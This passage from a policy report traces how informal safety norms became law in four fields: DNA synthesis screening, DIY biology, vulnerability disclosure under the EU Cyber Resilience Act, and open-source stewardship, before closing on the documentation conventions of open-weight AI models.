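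Two bills before Congress would extend screening to private buyers. The Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for everyone who sells to American customers. The bill includes a system for detecting orders that a buyer has split among suppliers. A House bill, H.R. 10197, has similar aims. In mid-November the Nuclear Threat Initiative was urging sponsors to merge the bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Until Congress passes a law, a future president can revise the whole system.

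The suppliers themselves want a law because firms that screen have to compete with firms that save money by not screening, and a universal rule would remove that disadvantage. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) praised the Senate bill for setting standards that many leading American firms already follow, so the bill would, in effect, turn an industry norm into law. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists industry support among the reasons for the policy's momentum, but also regulatory capture among the risks.

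Support for mandatory screening of nucleic acid synthesis now extends well beyond the industry, partly because people fear that AI will make dangerous pathogens easier to create. In June 2026, life scientists, technologists and former White House officials signed an open letter calling for it (reposted in HEAL Security, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026).

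Amateurs have no comparable place in the Senate bill. Suppliers could offer faster review to "institutional customers" with a record of legitimacy, such as accredited universities. A well-run community lab might qualify, but a person working at home would not. The Commerce Department would have to consult industry experts, academics and researchers about which sequences to list, but the bill does not mention community labs or their safety committees. It does provide for exemptions from customer checks for clearly harmless products, which could make buying much easier for hobbyists, since most of their work is at the lowest safety level.

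Europe has made less progress on screening than on licensing. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would require suppliers to carry out screening. The draft dates from December 2025 and was still under discussion in July 2026, according to The Munich Eye's *EU Faces Scrutiny Over Biotech Competitiveness Measures*. National ministers agreed a negotiating position on an accompanying directive in June, according to Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026). That directive updates the rules on genetically modified micro-organisms and on processing organs, according to the Cyprus News Agency's *Το Συμβούλιο ΕΕ υιοθέτησε διαπραγματευτική θέση για Οδηγία Ευρωπαϊκής Πράξης για Βιοτεχνολογία*. Britain and New Zealand also have screening initiatives. Hopkins suggests that American rules could spread screening further, because foreign suppliers will want access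 to the American market.

### Whether the codes made law unnecessary

Mehlman and colleagues think self-regulation has been adequate so far. They know of no reports of dangerous lapses in community labs, and they argue that heavier regulation could drive experimenters underground, where the community would know less about risky work and have less chance to oversee it. On this view, American lawmakers left the labs alone because self-regulation was working.

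But the clean record is weak evidence that the codes worked, because most members could not have done much harm anyway. In the Wilson Center survey, only 13% of respondents had synthesised a gene in the previous two years, and fewer than half had added a gene to bacteria. Mehlman and colleagues themselves say that work with dangerous infectious agents requires more sophistication than most home labs have. If community practice did prevent accidents, it was more likely because lab committees could reject particular experiments than because a code told people to be safe.

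It is also unclear how many people those committees reach. Brookings' *Do it yourself biology shows safety risks of an open innovation* (2017) counted nearly 30,000 people in the American movement and described most DIY biologists as having little or no formal training. Yet 19% of the survey's respondents had doctorates and another 27% had master's degrees. The Brookings figure includes "enthusiasts" and "followers", many of whom may never do an experiment, but the difference in training suggests that the survey mostly reached the committed core. More training does not clearly mean less risk, because a trained biologist is less likely to have an accident but more capable of deliberate harm.

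The codes were too general for any legislature to adopt, but lawmakers did not adopt the much more specific lab rules or handbook either. DIY biology lacked a community body with the standing to maintain one set of rules for everyone. Grushkin and colleagues wrote in 2013 that no single voice could speak for the community. The National Association of Rocketry, by contrast, had a vote on the committee that wrote the fire code.

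Even a precise code backed by a strong association would not have dealt with the people lawmakers were worried about. Zayner was well known among DIY biologists and spoke at their conferences, but no lab's rules applied to what he did with his own body. Someone planning an attack would have no reason to follow a code but might still need to buy DNA, so screening by suppliers would be worthwhile even if every community lab were perfectly run. Good lab practice may still help explain why the United States has no licensing law for amateur labs.

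People who work alone still have few places to ask safety questions. Mehlman and colleagues propose a voluntary review board, modelled on Ask a Biosafety Expert, that would arrange liability cover for experimenters who submitted their projects. If an experiment harmed someone, they would like courts to presume that an experimenter who followed the board's advice had acted reasonably, unless the evidence showed otherwise. That would give the community's judgement some legal weight without a new statute. But the board would also have to insure its own reviewers, and the earlier service closed because of the cost of insurance.

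## Vulnerability disclosure, from custom to legal duty

The DIY biologists' codes were too vague for a legislature to copy. Security researchers had developed a more specific norm, and the European Union has now written much of it into law. The norm covers whom to tell, and when, after finding a flaw in software that other people use.

If someone who finds a security flaw tells only the company that makes the software, the company can prepare a fix before attackers learn of the flaw, but it may ignore the report. Publishing the full details immediately warns users and shames the company into acting, but it also informs attackers. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder reports the flaw privately, gives the company time to fix it, and publishes after the fix or when the time runs out.

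### From mailing lists to the 90-day deadline

In the early 1990s, someone who found a software flaw could report it to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which the US government had funded after a worm disrupted the internet in 1988. The center passed reports to manufacturers and usually published nothing until the manufacturer had a fix. Many researchers thought this let companies leave flaws unfixed for as long as they liked. In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list where people posted full details of flaws, sometimes with working attack code. This practice became known as full disclosure.

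A researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy was one of the first to write down a compromise. The researcher's *RFPolicy* (2000) gave a company five working days to reply to a report but set no deadline for a fix. If the company replied and stayed in touch, the finder was supposed to help it reproduce the problem and hold off publishing, and the company was supposed to credit the finder. If the company went silent, the finder could publish. Later that year, the CERT Coordination Center announced that it would generally publish after 45 days, whether or not a fix existed.

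Companies disliked being rushed. Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, argued in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001) that researchers who published attack code had helped the people who wrote that year's worms. In 2002 the researchers Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal proposed a common disclosure procedure to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. They withdrew it after members objected that the subject was outside the group's remit.

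The best-known deadline came from Project Zero, a team that Google set up in 2014 to find flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. It gave every company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Google changed its rule the following month, faster than a legislature probably could have, by adding a grace period of up to 14 days for companies with a fix already scheduled.

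Meanwhile the custom had become an international standard. ISO/IEC 29147, first published in 2014 and revised in 2018, gives companies guidance on how to receive reports, communicate with finders and publish advisories. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers how companies investigate and fix vulnerabilities internally. Neither sets a universal deadline for publication, the issue researchers and companies had argued about most.

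### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) puts these practices directly into law rather than making the ISO standard binding. Its main duties apply to manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the EU, not to most open-source developers. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

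| Clause | What the manufacturer must do | Earlier practice | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13(8) | Have a coordinated disclosure policy and deal with flaws that insiders or outsiders report | ISO/IEC 29147 recommended it | 11 December 2027 |
| Article 13(17) | Name a single contact point that does not rely only on automated tools | Many companies published a security address | 11 December 2027 |
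| Article 13(6) | Report a flaw in a component to whoever maintains it, and share any fix the manufacturer has written | Expected among open-source developers, but voluntary | 11 December 2027 |
| Article 14(1) and (2) | Report flaws that attackers are exploiting to the authorities | No general equivalent | 11 September 2026 |
| Article 14(8) | Tell affected users about an exploited flaw and how to protect themselves | Public advisories, usually once a fix existed | 11 September 2026 |

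Article 14 requires manufacturers to report exploited flaws to the authorities in three stages. Within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, the manufacturer sends an early warning, which must list the EU countries where it knows the product is available. Within 72 hours, it describes the general nature of the flaw and the attack, along with anything users can do about it. The final report covers the flaw's severity, the fix and any information about the attacker, and is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available, however long that takes. For severe security incidents, the first two stages are the same, and the final report is due within a month of the second report.

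Manufacturers file reports through one online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Each report goes to ENISA and to the national response team in the country where the company makes most of its security decisions. That team passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold.

The European Commission's July 2026 guidance on the Act is not binding, as Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes, but it answers several practical questions. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, manufacturers must keep reporting exploited flaws after they stop supporting a product. They need not report exploitation they already knew about before 11 September. If the flaw is in someone else's component, a manufacturer must report it to the authorities only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*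 says that a customer complaint or press report can trigger the reporting deadline, so companies need to decide who judges whether a complaint is evidence of an attack.

The Commission moved closer to the custom on flaws in components. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, had worried that manufacturers would have to send fixes upstream in a prescribed format that did not suit maintainers. The final guidance tells manufacturers to use the maintainer's own disclosure process where one exists. They need not report a flaw that the maintainer already knows about. A small project can therefore decide how large companies must report flaws to it to meet their legal duty.

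The Act kept private reporting, a known contact and time to repair, but left out the finder's deadline. Its preamble describes a process in which the manufacturer can diagnose and fix a flaw before anyone discloses the details to third parties or the public. The reporting articles neither entitle a finder to publish after 90 days nor forbid it. The threat of publication, which had made companies take private reports seriously, remains a norm among researchers. Regulators can now pressure a company that ignores reports, but a finder whose email goes unanswered may still get a faster response by setting a publication date.

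### The objection to telling the authorities

Under the older custom, governments had no automatic right to hear about a flaw. In October 2023, while the Act was still a draft, more than fifty security experts signed an open letter against the 24-hour rule. They warned that dozens of agencies would hold details of unfixed flaws, which thieves could steal and governments could use for spying. They also feared that researchers would stop reporting flaws to companies if their findings might go straight to a state. They wanted the Act to require reports only after a fix was available, and to ban explicitly the use of those reports for surveillance or attack.

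The worry about theft has persisted. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), published by cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law, calls the resulting registry a powerful defensive tool but "an extraordinary target" in the wrong hands.

Supporters of the reporting duty reply that attackers already know about an exploited flaw, so secrecy mainly keeps other potential victims from protecting themselves. The duty applies only when the exploitation is malicious, so it doesn't cover a flaw that a researcher has found and tested in good faith. The national team that receives a report can delay passing it on for security reasons, for instance while a coordinated disclosure is under way. In December 2025 the European Commission supplemented the *Cyber Resilience Act*'s reporting rules with an act that sets the conditions for such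 delays. In rarer cases even ENISA gets only an outline until the danger has passed. Information about unfixed flaws should circulate only among people who need it.

This reply is convincing when attackers are using a flaw widely. The reply is weaker when one group is quietly using the flaw against a few targets, because most of the people who receive the report would not already have known about it. The safeguards limit how widely a report is shared after it arrives, but a national team still receives it within a day. The reporting articles also lack the explicit ban on intelligence use that the experts wanted, so the final text met their concern about governments less well than their concern about research.

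### The first three months of reporting

The platform opened on time in September 2026, but only for compulsory reports. The Act also lets anyone, including researchers, voluntarily report a flaw to a national team or to ENISA. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, ENISA has postponed voluntary reporting through the platform to a later phase and has not given a date. Researchers can still contact a national team directly.

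The day before the duty began, Bitkom, Germany's digital trade association, said in a press release, *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), that only three in ten companies were prepared. Seyfferth (2026), in *Cyberresilienz-Gesetz*, reported on 1 November that Germany's law to implement the Act was still a draft, with two deadlines already missed. The draft would make the federal cybersecurity office the supervisor for connected products and give it 141 posts.

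A month later, the government said in its first assessment that reporting was working but that problems remained with testing bodies and capacity, according to heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The government was assessing its own system, and there seem to be no public figures yet on how many reports companies have filed. ENISA's first trend report is not due until September 2028. Until figures appear, nobody outside the authorities can tell whether the warnings reach other companies in time to prevent attacks.

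### Legal protection for people who look for flaws

Researchers who follow coordinated disclosure tell a company that they have been probing its product, and the company may treat that message as an admission of a crime. The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits access to computers without authorisation and has no general exception for research.

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Under the policy, researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and must do so in a way designed to avoid harm. They must also use their findings mainly to make products or their users safer. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet does not qualify.

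The department took this definition from an exemption to copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally bans breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, including the software inside cars, phones and medical devices. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses. The Librarian first exempted good-faith security research in 2015, widened the exemption in 2018 and 2021, and renewed it in 2024. That year the Librarian also refused a separate request to protect people who test generative AI systems for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Copyright Office had concluded that their difficulties came mostly from companies' terms of service and account bans, which section 1201 does not control.

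Both protections are weaker than a right written into a statute. The Justice Department can change its policy without Congress, and defendants cannot enforce it in court. The policy also doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing under the same Act. The copyright exemption lapses unless the Librarian renews it, with the next decision due in 2027. It lets researchers break a digital lock but does not let them distribute the tools they used. Section 1201 also has a permanent exception for security testing, but it requires permission from the computer's owner or operator, which independent researchers often can't get. Researchers' advocates still want more protection, and in 2026 the Hacking Policy Council urged the White House's AI task force to protect legitimate security research in its recommendations.

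The European Act does not solve this problem either. Under the Act, reporting a flaw does not by itself increase anyone's liability, but this protection does not cover the testing that came before the report. For that testing, the Act's preamble only encourages member states to adopt guidelines against prosecuting researchers and to exempt them from civil liability.

Belgium has gone further by legally protecting, since 2023, people who look for flaws without permission, provided that they intend no harm, do no more than necessary and report promptly to the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre. They also need the centre's consent to publish. Belgian researchers therefore gain legal protection but give up the power to publish on their own deadline, which has been finders' main source of leverage since *RFPolicy*.

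### AI-found flaws and the shortage of fixes

All of these arrangements assume that flaws are hard to find and that a company receives a manageable number of reports. AI has changed that. By mid-November 2026, organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws for the year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reported that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October than in any earlier full year.

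The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, but there are now twice as many flaws, so the number exploited has also roughly doubled, to about 1,400 so far in 2026. Those are the flaws that can trigger the European 24-hour duty, so manufacturers and national teams may have more reports to handle than legislators expected when they passed the Act in 2024.

Microsoft can assign staff to the work, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) covers VulnCheck's critical review of a public ledger in which the AI company Anthropic lists flaws its models have found. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4% had a recorded fix. The gap between reports and recorded fixes is very large, even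 though some of the reports were probably recent and maintainers may have made fixes that the ledger did not yet show.

Worthless reports take up maintainers' time as well. The volunteers behind curl, a data-transfer tool built into a wide range of devices, stopped paying for vulnerability reports at the end of January 2026 after receiving a stream of AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist.

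A fixed deadline works badly in these conditions. If a finder with thousands of unfixed flaws published each one after 90 days, attackers would have a long list of targets and volunteers would have little chance of keeping up. But if the finder waited indefinitely, companies and projects could leave flaws unfixed, as they did before Bugtraq. Waiting has also become riskier, because an attacker with a similar model may find the same flaw. That risk is a reason to shorten deadlines, even though maintainers now need more time.

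The Act's clause on components may help a little from December 2027. Maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, so requiring manufacturers to send them more would do little good. The duty on manufacturers to share any fix they write is more useful, because it could bring the work of paid engineers into projects that volunteers maintain. But a manufacturer that removes the faulty component from its product has no fix to share.

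## Exemptions and assigned roles for open-source software

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, volunteers who maintain open-source software have no legal duty to fix the flaws that researchers and manufacturers report to them. The European Commission's first draft, from September 2022, could have imposed that duty on many of them. Open-source organisations campaigned against the draft, and lawmakers responded by exempting most of the community and creating a role with lighter duties for organisations that support it.

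### Software without a warranty

An open-source licence lets anyone use, study, change and redistribute a program, including for profit. In exchange, users accept it without a warranty. The popular MIT licence provides software "as is" and excludes the authors' liability for any damage. The GNU General Public License puts "the entire risk" of the program's quality and performance on the user.

These terms reflect a norm that whoever deploys software must check that it is safe enough for the job. Someone who publishes a program for reading log files cannot know whether people will run it on a home computer or in a hospital, but the company that installs it in the hospital can test it there or choose something else. Good maintainers still fix security flaws promptly, but out of professional habit or concern for their reputation, and they can stop whenever they like.

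EU product law puts duties on people who supply products commercially, whatever disclaimers their licences contain. Open-source authors therefore needed to know what the new law would count as commercial.

### The campaign against the 2022 draft

The preamble to the Commission's draft excluded free and open-source software that people developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. But it described commercial activity broadly, because large companies often give software away and earn money from related services. Charging for technical support could count, even if the fee only covered costs. A project that earned money this way risked a manufacturer's full duties and fines.

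Wikipedia's *Cyber Resilience Act* records that several free-software organisations warned of a "chilling effect" on open-source development. Three of them had somewhat different objections.

The Python Software Foundation, a non-profit that supports the Python programming language, warned in April 2023 that it might have to pay for harm caused by any product containing Python code, although it earned nothing from those products. It wanted the law to hold the company that sold the product responsible, and to exempt public software repositories such as the one it runs for Python libraries.

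The Eclipse Foundation hosts hundreds of projects, many of them used in industry. Its director, Mike Milinkovich, objected in January 2023 that the foundation would have to assess and document every project as if it were a commercial product.

Debian, a volunteer project that produces a Linux operating system, rejected the distinction between commercial and non-commercial software. In a statement its members approved by vote in December 2023, Debian explained that it does not track who employs its contributors or who funds the programs it distributes. It also argued that developers would publish less if they needed legal advice before giving their work away.

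The final Cyber Resilience Act (2024) changed the text on most of these points.

| Subject | 2022 draft | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Paid technical support | Could make a project commercial | Could do so only if the price does more than recover actual costs |
| Donations | Not mentioned | Not commercial if the recipient does not intend to make a profit |
| Who paid for development | Could matter, because the exclusion referred to how people developed the software | Does not matter |
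| People who contribute code to someone else's project | No separate rule | Outside the Act |
| Sites that host code | No separate rule | Hosting alone does not count as putting a product on the market |
| Foundations | Either exempt or full manufacturers | Can be "open-source software stewards" |

Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states had settled the main terms by the end of November 2023, so Debian's vote came too late to influence them much. TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common standards for EU’s Cyber Resilience Act* quotes Milinkovich as saying that "the process worked, and the open source community was listened to". He had helped lead the campaign and had reason to call it a success, but the changes largely support his claim. Debian got less of what it wanted, since the rules still depend on whether an activity is commercial.

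Unlike DIY biologists, the campaigners had foundations with paid staff, including people who could read a draft regulation and propose different wording. Seven of these foundations, including Eclipse, Python and Apache, then agreed to develop common standards for complying with the Act.

### Stewards and manufacturers

Most open-source software is outside the Act because its publishers do not make money from it. The Act covers software supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", and its preamble excludes open-source software that the publisher does not monetise. (Open-source AI models have a separate exemption under the EU's AI Act.)

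A steward is an organisation that gives sustained support to particular open-source software "intended for commercial activities" and keeps it viable, without being its manufacturer. Only a legal person can be a steward, so an individual volunteer cannot be one. The preamble mentions foundations, as well as companies that publish open-source software they do not sell.

The European Union's *Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024), Article 24 of the Act, gives stewards three main duties. They must write a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of flaws. They must cooperate with the authorities on request. They also have some of a manufacturer's reporting duties, but only as far as they are involved in developing the software or running the systems that developers use. An authority can order a steward to correct a breach but cannot fine it,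 and under the preamble, member states should not impose other financial penalties.

A manufacturer has the full set of duties. It must assess and document its product's security risks and apply the CE mark, which declares compliance with EU rules. It must normally handle flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Stewards may not use the CE mark, because they have not met the requirements it stands for.

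### Donations, paid support and hosting

The meaning of "commercial activity" was still open to dispute, so the Commission addressed it in its roughly 80-page, non-binding guidance of 27 July 2026. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, the Commission approved the content in July and will formally adopt the guidance once all the translations are ready, but Orrick treats it as already adopted.

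The table uses the summaries by Orrick and Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* (2026).

| What the publisher does | Does this make the publisher a manufacturer? |
|---|---|
| Puts a donation link on the project's website | No, even if donations exceed costs |
| Gives essential updates only to people who donate | Yes, because the donation works as a price |
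| Sells optional training, consulting or support for freely available software | No |
| Sells a paid edition alongside a free one | Yes for the paid edition, no for the free one |
| Requires users to hand over personal data for advertising | Yes |
| Accepts sponsorship or public funding for development | No |

Non-profit organisations have more freedom because, under the preamble, their development of open-source software does not count as commercial if all their earnings after costs go to non-profit aims. A non-profit that earned money from a free browser through deals with search engines could therefore be a steward, while a company with the same business model would be a manufacturer.

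The guidance is more generous about donations than the Act's preamble, which lists accepting more in donations than the software costs to develop and provide as a possible sign of commercial activity. Volunteers can probably rely on the guidance because national authorities are likely to follow it, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The rule on hosting is harder to apply. Under the preamble, a site that merely hosts code is not supplying a product, but hosting is also among the kinds of support that can make an organisation a steward. The difference seems to be whether the host takes responsibility for keeping a particular project going, as a foundation does when it adopts a project and manages its releases. A repository that accepts uploads from anyone does not take on that responsibility.

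The guidance also assigns responsibility for a project's software to the people who publish it and make the main decisions about its development and releases. Someone who only contributes a correction is not responsible for the software, however important the correction is.

### A volunteer's library in a company's router

Suppose a volunteer writes a small library that interprets network messages and publishes it for free, with a donation link. A non-profit foundation adopts the project, provides its servers and helps manage its releases. A company then builds the library into a home router that it sells in Europe.

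The volunteer has no duties under the Act, even if the router company donates every month or pays for a new feature that everyone can use. If the volunteer starts selling a faster edition to businesses, they become the manufacturer of that edition, but the free one remains outside the Act.

The foundation is a steward, because it gives lasting support to software that companies put in their products. It needs a written policy on matters such as where to report a flaw and who deals with it. If an intruder breaks into its servers and could tamper with the library, the foundation must report the break-in as a severe incident. If its own engineers work on the code, it must also report flaws that attackers are exploiting. A foundation that only looked after the project's name and donations would have neither reporting duty.

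The company counts as the manufacturer of the whole router, including the parts it got for free. Before selling the router, it has to exercise "due diligence" on the library, for example by checking whether the library gets regular security updates, looking it up in public databases of flaws, or running extra tests. Routers are also on the Act's list of "important" products, so the company can assess its own compliance only if it follows recognised European standards. Otherwise it needs an outside assessor.

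Suppose a researcher finds a serious flaw in the library two years later, when the volunteer has lost interest. Nobody can make the volunteer fix it, but the company must still fix its routers by repairing the library, replacing it or removing the feature that used it. The company must also report the flaw to whoever maintains the library and share any repair it has written. If attackers are already using the flaw against its routers, the 24-hour reporting deadline applies.

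The company that deployed the software is responsible for it, much as it always was under open-source licences. But a regulator can now enforce that responsibility, and the company cannot avoid it by blaming the volunteer developer.

### Age checks on operating systems

American states faced a similar problem with child-safety laws. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, passed in 2025, requires operating-system providers to obtain a user's age or birth date at account setup and make the user's age range available to apps. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) explains that this makes sense for Apple's iOS or Microsoft's Windows, where one company controls account setup and can build the system that sends age signals.

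Many Linux systems have no central accounts, and their maintainers may be a small team or a group of volunteers. The law also seemed to make people responsible for age checks merely for contributing code to an operating system or app. Open-source organisations, developers and users warned that smaller projects might have to stop serving people in the states concerned.

California legislators responded by revising a follow-up bill. According to Slater, the revised bill covers complete consumer operating systems and apps, not the components inside them. It also excludes anyone who distributes an operating system or app under a licence that lets recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. Colorado took a similar approach in its age-attestation legislation.

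The states created these exemptions without assigning a role like that of the steward. California's exclusion depends on the licence, whereas treatment under Europe's Cyber Resilience Act depends mainly on whether the publisher makes money. A company that sells computers with its own freely licensed Linux system could therefore be exempt from California's age rules but still have the full obligations of a manufacturer under the European Act.

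### Knowledge and control

Slater concludes from these cases that a person's legal duties should depend on what they actually know and control. Slater objects to laws that expect developers to monitor and control what other people do with software after downloading it, but does not argue that open software should be free of regulation.

The principle explains the router example well. The volunteer does not know that the library is in a router and cannot update routers in people's homes. The company knows what it has sold and can send out an update. The steward's reporting duties also follow the principle closely, because they grow with the steward's involvement.

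The Californian exclusion fits less well, because a licence is only a rough guide to control. A company that published its operating system under an open licence would be exempt even if it ran the accounts of nearly all its users and so had the knowledge and control needed to check their ages. A hobbyist who gave away a small operating system without permission to modify it would still be covered by the law, despite running no accounts. Legislators may have preferred the licence test because it is much easier to apply, and few companies are likely to open their code just to avoid asking for a birth date.

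Developers can also choose how much control they keep. A developer who designs a product without accounts or automatic updates has less control over what happens later, and may have fewer duties under Slater's principle. Volunteers usually do this to save money or protect privacy, but a large company might do it to avoid responsibility. A legislator applying the principle would therefore need to consider how much control the company could reasonably have kept.

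### Whether anyone is accountable for shared code

Critics of such exemptions can point to the importance of the exempt code. *Anerkennung und Besserstellung von Open-Source-Software-Stewards* (Schoo, Kroker and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from Germany's computer science society, cites a survey in which about 73% of German companies used open-source components, but only about half of those helped develop them. The brief uses these figures to argue for more support for stewards. The figures also suggest that many companies depend on code they do nothing to maintain.

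The attempted sabotage of XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found in most Linux systems, shows how serious the security risks of volunteer-run software can be. An attacker spent about two years winning the trust of the project's overworked volunteer maintainer, became a co-maintainer, and hid a backdoor in the code. A Microsoft engineer found the backdoor by luck in March 2024 after noticing that logins were unusually slow.

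Under the new scheme, individual maintainers and unpaid helpers would have no duties, and a small project may have no steward. The due-diligence checks in the Act's preamble might not have helped, because the project was getting regular updates and no database listed the backdoor, which nobody knew about. Only extra security tests had much chance of finding it.

Legal duties for the maintainer would probably not have prevented the attack. The maintainer already had too much work, and the threat of fines might have made them hand over the project sooner. The attacker would have ignored the law. Paid help would have been more useful, and companies have more reason to provide it now that they are responsible for flaws in the components they ship. The EU's revised product liability rules give them another reason, since manufacturers can be liable for damage caused by missing security updates.

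The Act also gives officials ways to find and support important components. National authorities can ask manufacturers for lists of the software in their products and use those lists to work out which open-source projects Europe depends on. The Commission can set up voluntary security attestations, in which someone checks an open-source project against the Act's requirements. A manufacturer or public body can pay for the check so the project's volunteers don't have to.

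This reply works less well when there is no manufacturer. A small business that downloads a free web server and runs it itself has nobody to turn to under the Act if the software is unsafe. The reply also depends on companies choosing to help. A manufacturer can meet its duties by repairing its own copy and sharing the repair, without paying anyone to maintain the project. Buyers may also avoid volunteer projects instead of funding them. The risk consultancy Thomas Murray (2026) advises clients to treat components that are unmaintained or backed only by a steward as "a heightened risk".

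### Unsettled questions about stewards

Organisations that give a project only occasional or minor help still do not know whether they are stewards. The Cybersecurity Coalition asked the Commission to exempt them, but the final guidance did not clearly do so. Debian, for example, is not a legal person and so cannot be a steward, but an American non-profit, Software in the Public Interest, holds its money and trademarks. Whether that support makes the non-profit a steward depends on how authorities interpret "sustained" support and "viability".

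The open-source community has been cautious about deciding for itself who counts as a steward. A working group at the Eclipse Foundation wrote a white paper on stewards' duties, but the Eclipse Foundation (2025) told reviewers that the paper was not meant to provide rules for identifying stewards. According to heise online, the paper also leaves open which national authority supervises a steward in complicated cases, and the group believes that most projects have no steward. The OpenSSF, an industry-backed foundation for open-source security, also advises that not every project needs a steward. Rico (2026), who manages the Eclipse Foundation's compliance programme, thinks the community now understands enough to start preparing, although the regulatory picture is incomplete.

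Commentators also disagree about whether stewards may be businesses. Schoo and colleagues write that the law allows the role only on a non-profit basis. That is hard to reconcile with the Act's preamble, which includes among stewards organisations that publish open-source software "in a business context". Usually, this means a company that offers free and paid editions of a product. Orrick explains that such a company has a steward's duties for the free edition.

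The most practical dispute is about money. Schoo and colleagues complain that the Act gives stewards work but no funding. They want Germany to recognise existing open-source organisations as stewards whatever their legal form, limit their liability, and treat their work as charitable for tax purposes. Security attestations might bring in some income, but it is unclear how stewards could share it. In *CPANSec comments to Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act*, Nilsen asked on behalf of a security group for the Perl programming language whether a steward that sells attestations may pass some of the money to the maintainer. Nilsen also asked whether the payments would have to stop once they covered the maintainer's expenses, and whether a steward could donate to a maintainer who is one of its co-owners, as in a maintainer-owned cooperative.

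## The release and safety conventions of open-weight models

Developers of open-weight AI models took their most common licences from open-source software. Many also want a say in what people do with a model after downloading it, which those licences do not provide, so they have added their own documents, policies and tests. Most of these additions are less than ten years old, and people who adapt and redistribute the models often omit them.

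### Who makes the models and who writes the rules

Most people share open-weight models through Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts more than two million of them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed the site's download records from June 2020 to August 2025. Until late 2022, models from Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60% of downloads. Of the downloads of new models in the year to August 2025, 33.8% went to models from users with no listed affiliation, 23.8% to those from online or international groups, 17.1% to those from Chinese organisations and 15.8% to those from American ones.

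Few of those individuals train a model from scratch, which is very expensive. Instead, they fine-tune an existing model (train it further on their own data), merge several models into one, or quantise a model (store its parameters less precisely so that it runs on a smaller computer). An online group called lmstudio-community, which repackages other people's models for home computers, had 16.4% of that year's downloads, while the Chinese company DeepSeek had 9.6%. These figures count downloads by uploader, so they understate the influence of the companies that trained the original models.

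The companies and research groups that train models write most of the acceptable-use policies and decide what to test. Researchers proposed the model card and the first licences with use restrictions, and Hugging Face made the card a standard part of its site. Hobbyists write few of the conventions, but when they publish a modified model, they decide whether to keep the original's documentation and licence terms.

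### Model cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed the model card in 2019 as a short document describing a model's uses, tests and limits. On Hugging Face, the card is a text file that fills much of the model's web page. The platform's template has sections on bias, risks and limitations, but developers can leave them out. Some laws now require developers of the most powerful models to disclose safety risks, but for most other models, a developer who publishes a poor card risks only their reputation.

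*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all (99.6%) had a model card, and 75.2% had safety-specific fields. The most common safety topics were information security (288 models) and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks (256 models).

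The second figure probably overstates how well cards document safety, because the study searched for safety-related keywords, which can appear in vague warnings as well as in test results. Chae and colleagues complain that many cards warn of harmful output without explaining what was tested or when the safeguards failed. Cards also rarely disclose which other models shaped a model's behaviour, for instance by generating its training data.

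Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related terms a model card contained. The developer mattered much more, with Meta and Google using many such terms and Alibaba using few for its Qwen models. Users therefore don't seem to choose models for their documentation.

All 500 models were popular, however, and documentation on the rest of the site looks worse. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million models and found cards for only 67%. They also traced which models derived from which, and found that a derivative's card was about half as long as its parent's on average. About 30% of derivatives had cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated". A short card isn't always a bad one, since a hobbyist who compresses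 a model may have little new to report. But someone who sees only the derivative may never learn what the original developer found.

### Acceptable-use policies and restrictive licences

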